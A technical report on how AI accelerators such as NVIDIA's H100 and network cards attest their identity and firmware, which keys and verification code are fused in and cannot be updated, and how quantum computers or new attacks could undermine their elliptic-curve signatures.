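# Elliptic-Curve Keys Fused into Deployed AI Chips: What Can Be Updated and What Cannot

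## How a chip proves what it is and what it runs

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Through a process called attestation, a modern accelerator can remotely identify itself and report which firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) it has loaded. Cloud customers rely on attestation before they send confidential data to a rented machine, and some proposals for AI governance would have inspectors use it to learn which chips a data centre holds and what they run. The proof depends on keys and code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip before selling it, and most products now in service use elliptic-curve cryptography for this.

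A customer who rents an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, may want to check that the remote machine really contains one. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives NVIDIA's account of how this works. The customer's software generates a nonce, a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU puts the nonce into a report on its firmware and settings, signs the report, and returns it with a set of certificates. A verifier then checks the signature, the certificates and the reported values. The verifier may be NVIDIA's online service, software on the customer's own machine, or an outside service such as the one Intel (2026) offers for NVIDIA's H100 and B200. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report from before the machine was compromised, and NVIDIA's service stores each nonce for 24 hours so that it can reject a second use.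 The whole process depends on a private key, different in every H100, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. According to Nertney, the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key.

### Signatures, hashes and certificates

A public-key signature scheme uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner publishes. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message, without learning anything useful about the private key. The check fails if even one bit of the message changes.

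The signer normally signs a hash of the message. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 48 bytes for the common function SHA-384. NIST, the US standards institute, says that nobody should be able to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two inputs that produce the same output. The signer can therefore sign the hash of a firmware image instead of the full image, which may be many megabytes.

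ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, does its arithmetic on the points of a curve, where a fixed rule adds two points to give another. Everyone knows a base point G and its order n, the number of additions after which the multiples of G start to repeat. The private key is a random whole number d. The public key is the point Q = [d]G, meaning G added to itself d times. To sign a message M, the signer picks a fresh secret number k, computes the point [k]G, and takes its horizontal coordinate, reduced modulo n, as r. The signer then computes

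s = k⁻¹ (H(M) + r·d) mod n,

where H(M) is the hash of the message. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier, who knows Q but not d, computes the point [H(M)·s⁻¹]G + [r·s⁻¹]Q. Because Q is [d]G, this sum comes out as [k]G for a genuine signature, so its horizontal coordinate has to match r. Chips mostly use two standard curves, P-256 and P-384. On P-384 the numbers r and s take 48 bytes each, which makes a signature of 96 bytes.

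Computing Q from d takes a few hundred point doublings and additions. Computing d from Q means solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. An attacker who solves it for a given public key obtains the owner's private key and can sign anything in the owner's name, and no verifier can distinguish those signatures from genuine ones. NIST does not expect ECDSA to withstand a large quantum computer, and a mathematical advance could in principle have the same effect. The timing of the harm differs from that of broken encryption. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption is broken. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that a forger, by contrast, gains from a broken key only if someone still trusts it.

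A public key does not show whose it is, so a certification authority signs a certificate that names the key and its owner. Certificates form a chain when one authority vouches for the next. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) extracted the H100's chain and found five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by one for the GPU model and one for the "provisioner", which signs the certificate for the individual chip's identity key. That identity key signs a certificate for an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. The verifier discards the root certificate supplied by the GPU's driver and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

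NVIDIA does not have to be the only root of trust. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has drafted a specification that lets an operator issue its own certificates for the chips it has bought. The operator relies on the vendor's certificate chain when it issues a certificate, but its verifiers can then check reports against the operator's root alone.

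### From power-on to report

When a chip powers up, it runs its boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon and nobody can change. The boot ROM reads the fuses, one-time-programmable bits that hold keys, hashes of keys, counters and settings. It then loads the first mutable firmware, the earliest code that the manufacturer can replace in the field, and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating software. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) stresses that one failed check halts this whole process, which is called secure boot.

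The H100's chain of firmware checks begins in a small security processor. Its boot ROM checks the processor's firmware, and if the server has a separate controller on the circuit board, that controller checks the same firmware again. The security processor next checks the code for the processor that manages the GPU, and this second processor starts another security engine. Gu and colleagues pieced this order together from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, the open parts of the driver, patents and their own tests. NVIDIA publishes few details, and outsiders cannot observe the last step because it happens inside the chip.

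Secure boot is not sufficient, because old firmware with a known security hole still carries a valid signature, and whoever controls the host computer can alter the GPU's security settings. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) gives these as the reasons the H100 also needs attestation. The chip therefore also takes measurements, which are hashes of pieces of code or data. Measurements don't block anything, but they give a verifier a record to check. The H100's report contains 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. The reference files have their own signatures and certificate chain, so a verdict of "genuine and up to date" depends on more keys than the one inside the GPU.

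Many chips tie their keys to the measurements through DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) has the chip read a random device secret, hash the first code it is about to run, and mix the two with a one-way function, for instance

HMAC(device secret, H(first code)),

where HMAC is a hash function that takes a key. The chip then locks the secret away until the next reset and hands only the result to the firmware, which can derive keys from it; altered firmware gets a different result, and so cannot obtain the keys of the genuine version.

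Even a legitimate security patch to the measured code changes the result, and with it every key derived from that result. Designers can avoid this by choosing what to measure first. The Trusted Computing Group used to call that code "first mutable code" and now calls it "first measured code", because in some chips it cannot change. In Caliptra, an open design for the security block of data-centre chips, the base identity depends on code in ROM, so it survives firmware updates. Keys further along the chain still change. For the ConnectX-8 network adapter, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows one certificate with a hash of the first mutable firmware and the hardware configuration, followed by another with a hash of the runtime firmware. The key of the last certificate signs the report.

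The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) carries the certificates and reports between a device and whoever queries it. Its commands fetch the certificate chain, issue a challenge, collect measurements and negotiate which algorithms to use. The version that NVIDIA (2025) documents lists one hash function, SHA-384, and one curve, P-384, so negotiation can only select those two.

### Four different things called "fused keys"

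When people say a chip's keys are fused in and cannot change, they may mean any of four things, two of which are not keys.

| Fixed item | What it consists of | Secret? | Who shares it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | Random bits | Yes | One chip only | Serves as raw material for other keys |
| Device identity key | A private key, usually elliptic-curve | Yes | One chip only | Gives attestation reports their authority |
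| Hash of the firmware-signing public key | A short fingerprint | No | A whole product line | Determines whose firmware the boot ROM accepts |
| Verification code | A program in the boot ROM | No | Every chip with that ROM | Carries out the signature check |

The device secret is not tied to a particular signature scheme, so the same random bits could seed an elliptic-curve key or another kind of key. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a derived key's security strength in bits cannot exceed the secret's length in bits. Because the derivation is one-way, an attacker who works out a derived private key from its public key still does not have the device secret.

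The device identity key is more exposed because it works with only one algorithm and its public half is in a certificate that the chip hands out on request. Some chips store the key, as Nertney reports of the H100, while DICE chips can recompute it from the device secret at every start. The H100 seems to mix the two approaches, since Gu and colleagues describe both a fused identity key and an attestation key that the GPU derives from "its fused secret" and firmware measurements. Their account of the derivation does not establish whether that secret is the identity key or a separate value, which matters to anyone hoping to give the chip new keys later.

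The hash of the firmware-signing public key doesn't need to be secret. The manufacturer keeps the private key, which may sign firmware for a whole product line. The public key usually comes with the firmware, and the boot ROM uses it only if its hash matches the one in the fuses. Storing a hash instead of the full key saves space, and it works as long as nobody can overwrite the hash. On the H100, the driver supplies a public key along with the image and the signature, which implies that something inside the chip can tell NVIDIA's key from an attacker's. How the chip does this is still partly guesswork. For the H100's last security engine, *Demystified* could only speculate that the key is stored in hardware or in one-time-programmable memory.

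The last of the four is the verification code, which is the easiest to forget. A manufacturer might leave spare fuses for the fingerprint of a replacement key, but if the boot ROM code can check only ECDSA signatures, the replacement must also be an ECDSA key. The spare fuses would then let the manufacturer replace a stolen key but not a broken algorithm. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), treats both the public key and the verifying program as parts of the boot code that cannot be updated.

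### Why a browser can switch and a boot ROM cannot

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm in a working system without replacing the system. Barker and colleagues add that security and operations have to continue during the change.

A web browser comes close to this. When it connects to a site, the browser and the site agree on algorithms that both support. Developers can add a new algorithm in an ordinary software update, run it alongside the old one for as long as necessary, and then remove the old one. Even so, Barker and colleagues count 23 years for the full move from the Triple DES cipher to its successor, AES, much of it because of systems whose designers had never planned for a change.

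A boot ROM has no earlier stage that could update it, and its check has to run before any replaceable code. The ROM can be trusted because it is fixed. If an update could rewrite the check, an attacker with a forged update could too. *Crypto Agility for Embedded Systems* (Azouaoui, Bos and colleagues at the chip maker NXP, 2025) states that "Hardware RoTs cannot be crypto agile". An RoT, or root of trust, is the part of a system that every other part has to trust without verifying. The paper notes that a year can pass between the freezing of the code and the first deliveries, and that a chip may then stay on the market for more than ten years.

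A designer can build two verification programs into the ROM and let a fuse select between them. But both programs have to be included before manufacture, the second takes up chip area, and every additional algorithm gives attackers more to work on. For hardware that cannot be updated, Barker and colleagues recommend choosing the most conservative algorithm available, one that will last as long as the device.

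The candidates are post-quantum signature schemes, which are designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which roughly amount to solving large systems of linear equations that contain small deliberate errors. LMS and SLH-DSA rely only on hash functions. All three produce much larger signatures than ECDSA. The ML-DSA sizes below come from NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, and the other sizes come from Azouaoui and colleagues, who chose hash-based variants with a middle security level.

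| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 48 | 96 |
| LMS | 48 | 1,860 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA | 48 | 16,224 |

Published sizes for the hash-based schemes vary with the settings. For example, D'Onghia and Lioy give 2,500 to 12,000 bytes for LMS. The 1,860 bytes in the table match a variant with a 192-bit hash, whose key can sign at most 2²⁵ (about 33 million) messages.

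A small processor can check these signatures quickly. On a 200 MHz microcontroller without special hardware, Azouaoui and colleagues list verification times of 12 milliseconds for ML-DSA-65, 13 for LMS and 68 for SLH-DSA. Signing takes 31 milliseconds for ML-DSA-65, but 19 seconds for LMS and 77 for SLH-DSA. LMS also requires the signer to keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used, because reusing one destroys the security. The hash-based schemes, LMS and SLH-DSA, still suit secure boot, because the manufacturer signs only a few firmware releases a year and the chip only has to check them. ML-DSA is the more natural choice for attestation, where the chip itself has to sign a fresh report for every challenge.

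Larger signatures also add up in attestation, because every certificate in the chain contains one. Five P-384 signatures, enough for a chain like the H100's, take 480 bytes, while five ML-DSA-87 signatures take 23,135. These totals exclude the public keys and the signature on the report itself.

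## Which keys and checks are fixed in today's AI hardware

An AI server contains several chips that check firmware or sign attestation reports, and most have their own boot ROM, keys and certificates. In a typical H100 server, these include the GPUs, small security chips on the circuit boards, network cards and host processors. NVIDIA publishes more about how these parts sign reports than about how they check firmware. A single chip can use different signature schemes for the two jobs. For example, the H100 proves its identity with an elliptic-curve key, but at least one of its firmware checks uses RSA, an older scheme.

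### The H100's start-up checks

On H100 boards with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip starts first. Gu and colleagues identify it as the CEC1736, a controller made by Microchip. An NVIDIA engineer described its job in the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. The chip controls the board's flash memory, which stores firmware while the power is off, and acts as the root of trust for updates to that memory. At power-on, it reads and authenticates the firmware of the GPU's own security processor. It can also attest to its own state and to the flash contents over a separate management connection.

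The GPU's own security processor, which NVIDIA calls the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs independently of the host computer. The FSP's boot ROM authenticates the same firmware again, so an attacker with forged FSP firmware has to get past two checks in two separate chips. The engineer did not say which signature algorithm either check uses. If both use the same one, a break in that algorithm would defeat both checks.

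The following step is easier to examine, because the graphics driver takes part in it and Linux has an open-source driver for these GPUs. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the same sequence for the H100's generation, Hopper, and for its successor, Blackwell:

1. The driver waits until the FSP has completed its own secure boot.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the next piece of firmware, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and an RSA signature.
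3. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware.
4. The new firmware authenticates and loads the program that manages the GPU.

The firmware in steps 3 and 4 runs on another processor inside the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA typically ships this firmware with the driver, so an ordinary driver update can replace it.

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into primes. One of the driver's source files, the Linux kernel's *fsp.rs* (2026), allows 384 bytes (3,072 bits) for the public key. John Hubbard, an NVIDIA engineer, submitted the code that extracts the RSA key and signature from the firmware file. All three sources come from one driver project, so they are not independent of each other. They are still good evidence, because NVIDIA's own engineers work on this code and the GPU would not start if the driver supplied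 the wrong kind of signature.

A new mathematical attack on elliptic curves could reveal the H100's identity key. Attackers still could not forge this firmware signature, which uses RSA, unless the attack also worked for factoring. A large quantum computer would break both schemes.

It is less clear whether NVIDIA could replace the RSA check. The driver's message arrives after the FSP has finished its own secure boot, which suggests that updatable FSP firmware carries out the check. The Linux documentation does not confirm this, nor does it explain how the boot ROM verifies the FSP's firmware, a check that nobody can change after manufacture.

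Older NVIDIA GPUs have different fixed code. Nertney describes the V100's firmware check as AES authentication, in which the same secret key creates and verifies the authentication code. The T4 added firmware encryption, and the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, added the external microcontroller. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an Ampere GPU first runs the boot ROM of an engine called SEC2, which leads to an intermediate program and then to the GSP's firmware. NVIDIA replaced that sequence with the FSP in Hopper. An operator with several generations of GPU therefore has several boot ROMs to consider, and findings about the H100 may not apply to the A100.

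### Which part of the H100 signs its reports

NVIDIA's own accounts differ on which of the H100's processors signs attestation reports. In its patents, the signer is SEC2, which is also the only processor with access to the device identity key. In a talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference, it was the FSP. The engineer on the forum said it was the GSP, where one software partition handles SPDM messages and another signs them.

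The forum answer is the best-supported account of the H100. The engineer was answering a question about Hopper specifically, whereas companies draft patents to cover many possible designs. The certificate chain also fits this answer, since Gu and colleagues associate the H100's identity certificate with the GSP's boot ROM.

Which processor produces the signature matters for a change of algorithm, because NVIDIA would have to alter that processor's code. If the GSP's boot ROM signs the certificate for the attestation key, NVIDIA cannot change that step on chips it has already sold. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between SEC2 and the FSP makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. Their argument is reasonable for a customer who wants to check a report today.

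Nertney gives the identity key's type as ECC-384, a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. The attestation key below it lasts only until the next full reset, when the GPU generates it again deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same key.

The certificates are easier to replace than the identity key. The GPU supplies only the two lowest of the five certificates, for the identity key and the attestation key, and the driver supplies the other three. NVIDIA can issue new versions of those three and distribute them with software. It also runs a service that returns any GPU's identity certificate, given an identifier embedded in the chip. NVIDIA therefore already has a register that links individual GPUs to their public keys, although these are elliptic-curve keys.

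NVIDIA's servers also use elliptic curves. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a certificate for the service that reports whether H100 reference-value certificates are still valid. The certificate has a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, an ECDSA signature with SHA-384, and a validity period from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. NVIDIA has to renew certificates like this every few years, and can do so without changing customers' hardware.

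### Security chips elsewhere in the rack

NVIDIA gives a fuller list of algorithms for the GB200, a rack-scale system that combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPUs. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the rack's switch trays, which hold the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to each other. External root-of-trust chips attest to the firmware of four kinds of component on a tray:

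- the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration;
- a programmable logic chip;
- the tray's CPU;
- the NVSwitch chips.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip found in many computers, attests to the programs that load the tray's operating system.

NVIDIA lists SHA-384 as the only hash and ECDSA on P-384 as the only signature algorithm for every one of these parts. The tray's reports therefore provide independent evidence if one component is faulty, but not if P-384 is broken, because an attacker who could forge one part's report could use the same method to forge all the others.

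The external chips have updatable parts. Each chip stores its own firmware in two regions of internal flash memory and includes both regions in its measurements. It also reports on the two flash memories that hold the firmware of the component it protects. The BMC collects these reports and passes them to an outside verifier. The TPM's report goes separately through the tray's CPU, so a verifier that contacts only the BMC never receives it.

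Operators cannot choose whose certificates NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips present. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* specifies that every such chip comes with certificates that chain to an NVIDIA root, and that NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else. An operator who wants to stop relying on that root would have to wait for NVIDIA to provide an alternative.

### The certificate chain of a network card

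NVIDIA's ConnectX cards, which connect AI servers to the data-centre network, allow the operator more freedom. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered L1 to L6 from the root down and held in three kinds of storage.

L1 to L3 are part of the card's firmware image, so NVIDIA could replace them with a firmware update as long as the card still accepts NVIDIA's signature on the update. NVIDIA does not explain what each level represents on the network cards. For the TPM in NVIDIA's switch trays, *TPM Certificates* describes L1 as the company's identity root, L2 as the authority for TPM identities and L3 as the authority for a particular factory.

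The L4 certificate is specific to the individual card. NVIDIA writes it to write-protected memory during manufacture. It links the general certificates above it to the hardware and is the hardest of the six to replace.

At each boot, the card creates new copies of L5 and L6, the two certificates that contain firmware hashes, and keeps them in memory that is erased when the power goes off. NVIDIA says the "hardware root of trust" and "secure privileged code" create them together, but doesn't specify which does what. If unchangeable hardware or ROM code creates L5, its algorithm is as fixed as L4's, but if updatable code creates it, NVIDIA may be able to switch to another algorithm.

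NVIDIA gives SHA-384 as the hash in this chain but does not name the curve. It is probably P-384, the only curve NVIDIA lists for the parts of the GB200's switch trays. A certificate for the older ConnectX-7 card also suggests this. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* reproduces the certificate, which NVIDIA uses to sign the card's reference values and which has a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. The certificate is valid from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039. NVIDIA can revoke it early, but by issuing it the company allowed for fifteen years of reliance on an elliptic-curve signature.

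SPDM gives a device several numbered slots for certificate chains. On ConnectX-9, NVIDIA's chain occupies slot 0, and customers can install their own chains in other slots. The external root-of-trust chips do not allow customers to install their own chains. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *BlueField-3 Certificates* describe the same arrangement as on ConnectX-9 for the previous ConnectX card and for BlueField-3, a network card with its own general-purpose processor.

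A customer's certificate chain changes who vouches for the card, but a new certificate for an old elliptic-curve key leaves that key as weak as before. The certificate may also stop working. Under the Open Compute Project's draft specification, it becomes "deactivated" when an input to the key's derivation changes, because the device's key pair no longer matches the certificate. The spare certificate slots help against a broken algorithm only if the card can also produce a new kind of key.

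BlueField is also the clearest example in NVIDIA's documents of a boot ROM that checks the manufacturer's public key against a hash stored in fuses. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* states that the card stores the key itself outside the chip.

### The host processor

An H100 in confidential mode also depends on the server's CPU. Nertney lists three compatible CPU technologies: Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. All three protect a customer's virtual machine from whoever runs the physical server. The GPU passes its data to this virtual machine, so the customer has to verify the CPU as well. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protections too.

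Intel and AMD chose different algorithms. In their original format, Intel's TDX reports have ECDSA signatures on P-256, and the certificates between the processor and Intel's root also use P-256. In AMD's SEV-SNP, the key that signs a processor's reports is on P-384, but the two AMD certificates above it, including the root, have 4,096-bit RSA keys.

A customer who rents an H100 in an Intel server therefore relies on both curves. If P-256 were broken first, an attacker could impersonate the CPU without forging anything from the GPU. On an AMD server, an attack that worked only on elliptic curves would leave the RSA root certificate secure, but the attacker could compute the processor's private P-384 key from its public key and sign false reports. AMD could still use the root to certify replacement keys, which would help with recovery.

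The checks on the host's operating system are easier to change. According to Nertney, the motherboard keeps certificates from companies such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical in non-volatile memory and uses them to check the program that loads the operating system. The operating system then checks the drivers. Server makers can update the stored certificates in the field, but supporting a new algorithm also requires new code in the firmware that reads them.

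The following table covers NVIDIA's parts. "Undocumented" means that the NVIDIA papers and driver code discussed above do not give the answer.

| Part | Documented algorithms | Fixed | Updatable | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 384-bit elliptic-curve identity key; RSA-3072 with SHA-384 for GSP firmware | Boot ROM; identity key in fuses | FSP and GSP firmware; upper three certificates | How the boot ROM checks FSP firmware |
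| Blackwell GPU | RSA-3072 with SHA-384 for GSP firmware | Boot ROM; identity key in fuses | GSP firmware | Type of identity key; how the boot ROM checks FSP firmware |
| External root-of-trust chips in GB200 switch trays | ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384 for reports | NVIDIA as the only certificate issuer | The chips' own firmware | How they check other chips' firmware |
| ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 | SHA-384 for firmware hashes | L4 certificate | L1 to L3 certificates; customer chains in spare slots | Curve of each certificate; which code creates L5 and L6 |

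The record does not specify what kind of identity key Blackwell uses. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that both generations have a fused key and an on-chip root of trust, but it leaves the details of authentication algorithms out of scope. Blackwell may well use the same kind of key as the H100, but an operator planning a migration would need NVIDIA to confirm this.

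### Post-quantum checks in the boot ROM

A boot ROM can never gain a new signature scheme, so buyers of accelerators in late 2026 have good reason to ask which ones can already check a post-quantum signature. None of the NVIDIA documents discussed here describes such a check for Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

Some evidence suggests that Blackwell's start-up process as a whole is not ready for quantum attacks. The boot ROM's algorithm is unknown, but the driver code shows that the next step relies on RSA-3072. Even if the ROM checked a post-quantum signature on the FSP's firmware, an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge the signature on the GSP's firmware instead. NVIDIA would have to update the FSP's firmware to fix this, assuming the check is in the updatable part.

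Public information on Rubin is mostly about encryption. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This protects data moving between chips but does not affect how each chip checks its firmware, so a rack could encrypt all its traffic while its processors ran forged code.

According to NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, the switch chip of the same generation, NVLink 6, measures its firmware with SHA-512, while the GB200's switch trays use SHA-384. The longer hash doesn't indicate a post-quantum signature, because a device can also sign a SHA-512 hash with ECDSA.

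NVIDIA lists the NVLink 6 switch chip among the devices that attest through version 1.1 of SPDM. That version has no option for ML-DSA signatures. The industry group DMTF published it in 2020, four years before NIST completed the ML-DSA standard. The switch chip's attestation reports will need a newer version of SPDM before they can have standard post-quantum signatures, regardless of which signatures its boot ROM can check.

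NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* offers downloads of several certificates for Vera Rubin switch trays, from the root down to individual issuing authorities. The list gives only names and fingerprints, but an operator can open the files to see which signature algorithm each certificate names. This would show how NVIDIA vouches for a tray's identity, but not what a Rubin GPU's boot ROM can verify.

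Mass-produced chips can already perform post-quantum boot checks. Samsung's *Where Trust Begins* describes an Exynos phone processor that performs post-quantum verification from the boot ROM stage, inside an isolated security processor. Samsung's reasoning, which also applies to data-centre hardware, is that it expects its phone chips to operate for seven years or more, partly because of EU regulation, and to receive updates throughout that time.

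NVIDIA's documents don't cover AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which have their own boot code and root keys. AMD's server processors use a P-384 key, but its accelerators may use a different curve. An operator with a mixed fleet needs to find out from each manufacturer which algorithm the chip uses to sign its reports and which signatures its boot ROM can check.

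## How elliptic-curve signatures could stop being trustworthy

An operator who knows which curve each chip uses still has to judge how that curve might fail. A large quantum computer or a new mathematical attack could break it. In December 2026 the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. It did not name the algorithms, but most later reports point to 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256.

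### Three meanings of "broken"

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits. A key with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and each extra bit doubles the work. The standard attack on elliptic curves, Pollard's rho, takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, by the organisers of a public code-breaking contest, therefore puts the work at 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256 and 2¹⁹² for P-384.

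Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, points out that cryptographers call an algorithm broken once it proves weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack a working system. If an attack cut P-256's security from 128 bits to 110, attackers still could not forge signatures. A website's owner could move to a stronger algorithm at the next certificate renewal, but a chip keeps its fused identity key for as long as it is in service. The chip would therefore have less protection against later improvements in the attack.

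A more serious break would let an attacker recover private keys, but at a cost of millions of dollars per key. The identity key of a single H100 is seldom worth that much, because it lets the attacker impersonate only one GPU. A firmware-signing key or a manufacturer root could be worth it, since a whole product line depends on it. Reports from ordinary chips would still be useful to verifiers whose opponents could not afford the attack.

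If recovering a private key cost only a few thousand dollars, keys on that curve would no longer prove a chip's identity. An attacker could collect the chips' public keys and compute the matching private keys, while the chips kept working normally.

The computation needed to break each key could also drop suddenly. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) asks what an attacker would need besides the public key. One possibility is an enormous table, computed once. Every P-256 chip uses the same curve, so breaking the first key might take a great deal of computation and breaking the rest very little. Another possibility is a large number of signatures from one device. That would endanger attestation keys most, because they produce far more signatures than firmware-signing keys do.

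### Quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that lets a large enough quantum computer calculate the private key from the public key. Today's machines make too many errors to run it on real keys. Designers can correct the errors by combining many physical qubits, the machine's basic units, into each reliable "logical" qubit, but this makes the machine much larger.

In 2026, three company research teams estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. P-256 keys are the same length and should take a similar effort to break.

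*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google, 2026) assumes superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations, in effect a much larger version of Google's existing processors. The team withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets others confirm that the team has a working circuit of the stated size for the most computationally demanding step, without seeing the circuit.

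The French company Alice & Bob builds superconducting "cat" qubits, which resist one of the two main kinds of error. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) call their elliptic-curve figure a rough upper bound because they reused operations they had optimised for RSA. But they assume that qubits never flip between 0 and 1 during the computation. For their RSA calculation, a typical qubit would have to go about a century between flips. A much smaller calculation would require two months, which is still far longer than anything measured so far.

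IonQ, a US company, uses individual trapped ions as qubits. Its machine would be the smallest of the three and by far the slowest, according to *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026). Each 26-day attempt would have a 63% chance of success, so a key would take about 41 days on average.

The last column of the table follows from the others, assuming that the machine runs all year.

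| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time per attempt | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues (Google) | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 23,000 to 29,000 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (Alice & Bob) | Superconducting cat qubits | 29,588 | About 1 hour | About 8,500 |
| Häner and colleagues (IonQ) | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days | About 9 |

An attacker using Google's machine could do half of the computation in advance, because that half depends only on the curve, and would then need only 9 to 12 minutes once a public key appeared. That speed matters for Bitcoin, where a thief may have to finish before a transaction settles, which takes about ten minutes. It matters much less for chips, because the public half of an identity key stays the same for the chip's whole life and an attack that takes a month is fast enough.

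The speed of a quantum computer determines how many chips an attacker can impersonate. An attacker with IonQ's machine could break only nine keys a year, and would probably save it for firmware-signing keys and manufacturer root keys. An attacker with Google's machine could break all the identity keys in a large data centre within a few years.

Anyone who could break P-256 with a quantum computer could probably break P-384 with a somewhat larger one. The method of Babbush and colleagues needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key length, or roughly 1,700 for a 384-bit curve, compared with 1,200 for a 256-bit one. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that the number of operations in the usual methods grows with the cube of the key length, so a key 1.5 times as long takes about 3.4 times as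 many. If running time grew in proportion, Google's 18 to 23 minutes would become 60 to 80. This is only a rough extrapolation.

RSA would not be a safe alternative either. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that 22,593 cat qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in just over three days. The H100's 3,072-bit firmware key would take more resources to break, but not enough to keep it safe for long.

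Nobody has built any of these machines. The earliest dates come from IonQ, which sells quantum computers. It plans a machine with 10,000 physical qubits for 2027 and expects one of the size described in its paper in about 2028, which is best read as the early end of the range. The team at Alice & Bob, also a hardware company, says only that breaking RSA-2048 will become a practical test of quantum computers in "a few years".

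Governments and large companies are preparing for somewhat later dates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline for completing its post-quantum migration from 2035 to 2030, and that Google set itself a target of 2029. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish their most important migration work by the start of 2031. These dates are deadlines, which cautious planners set earlier than they expect the danger. Together with IonQ's roadmap, they suggest that the danger could arrive between about 2028 and some time in the 2030s.

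### The December 2026 warning

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. According to official statements reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. In a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity offices, the NSA said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

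The agencies did not name the affected algorithms, so cryptographers looked for clues in the NSA's advisory. The NSA tells operators to check their systems for any algorithm on its unapproved list. The list includes P-256 and every other elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. The NSA still accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for the root keys at the top of certificate chains.

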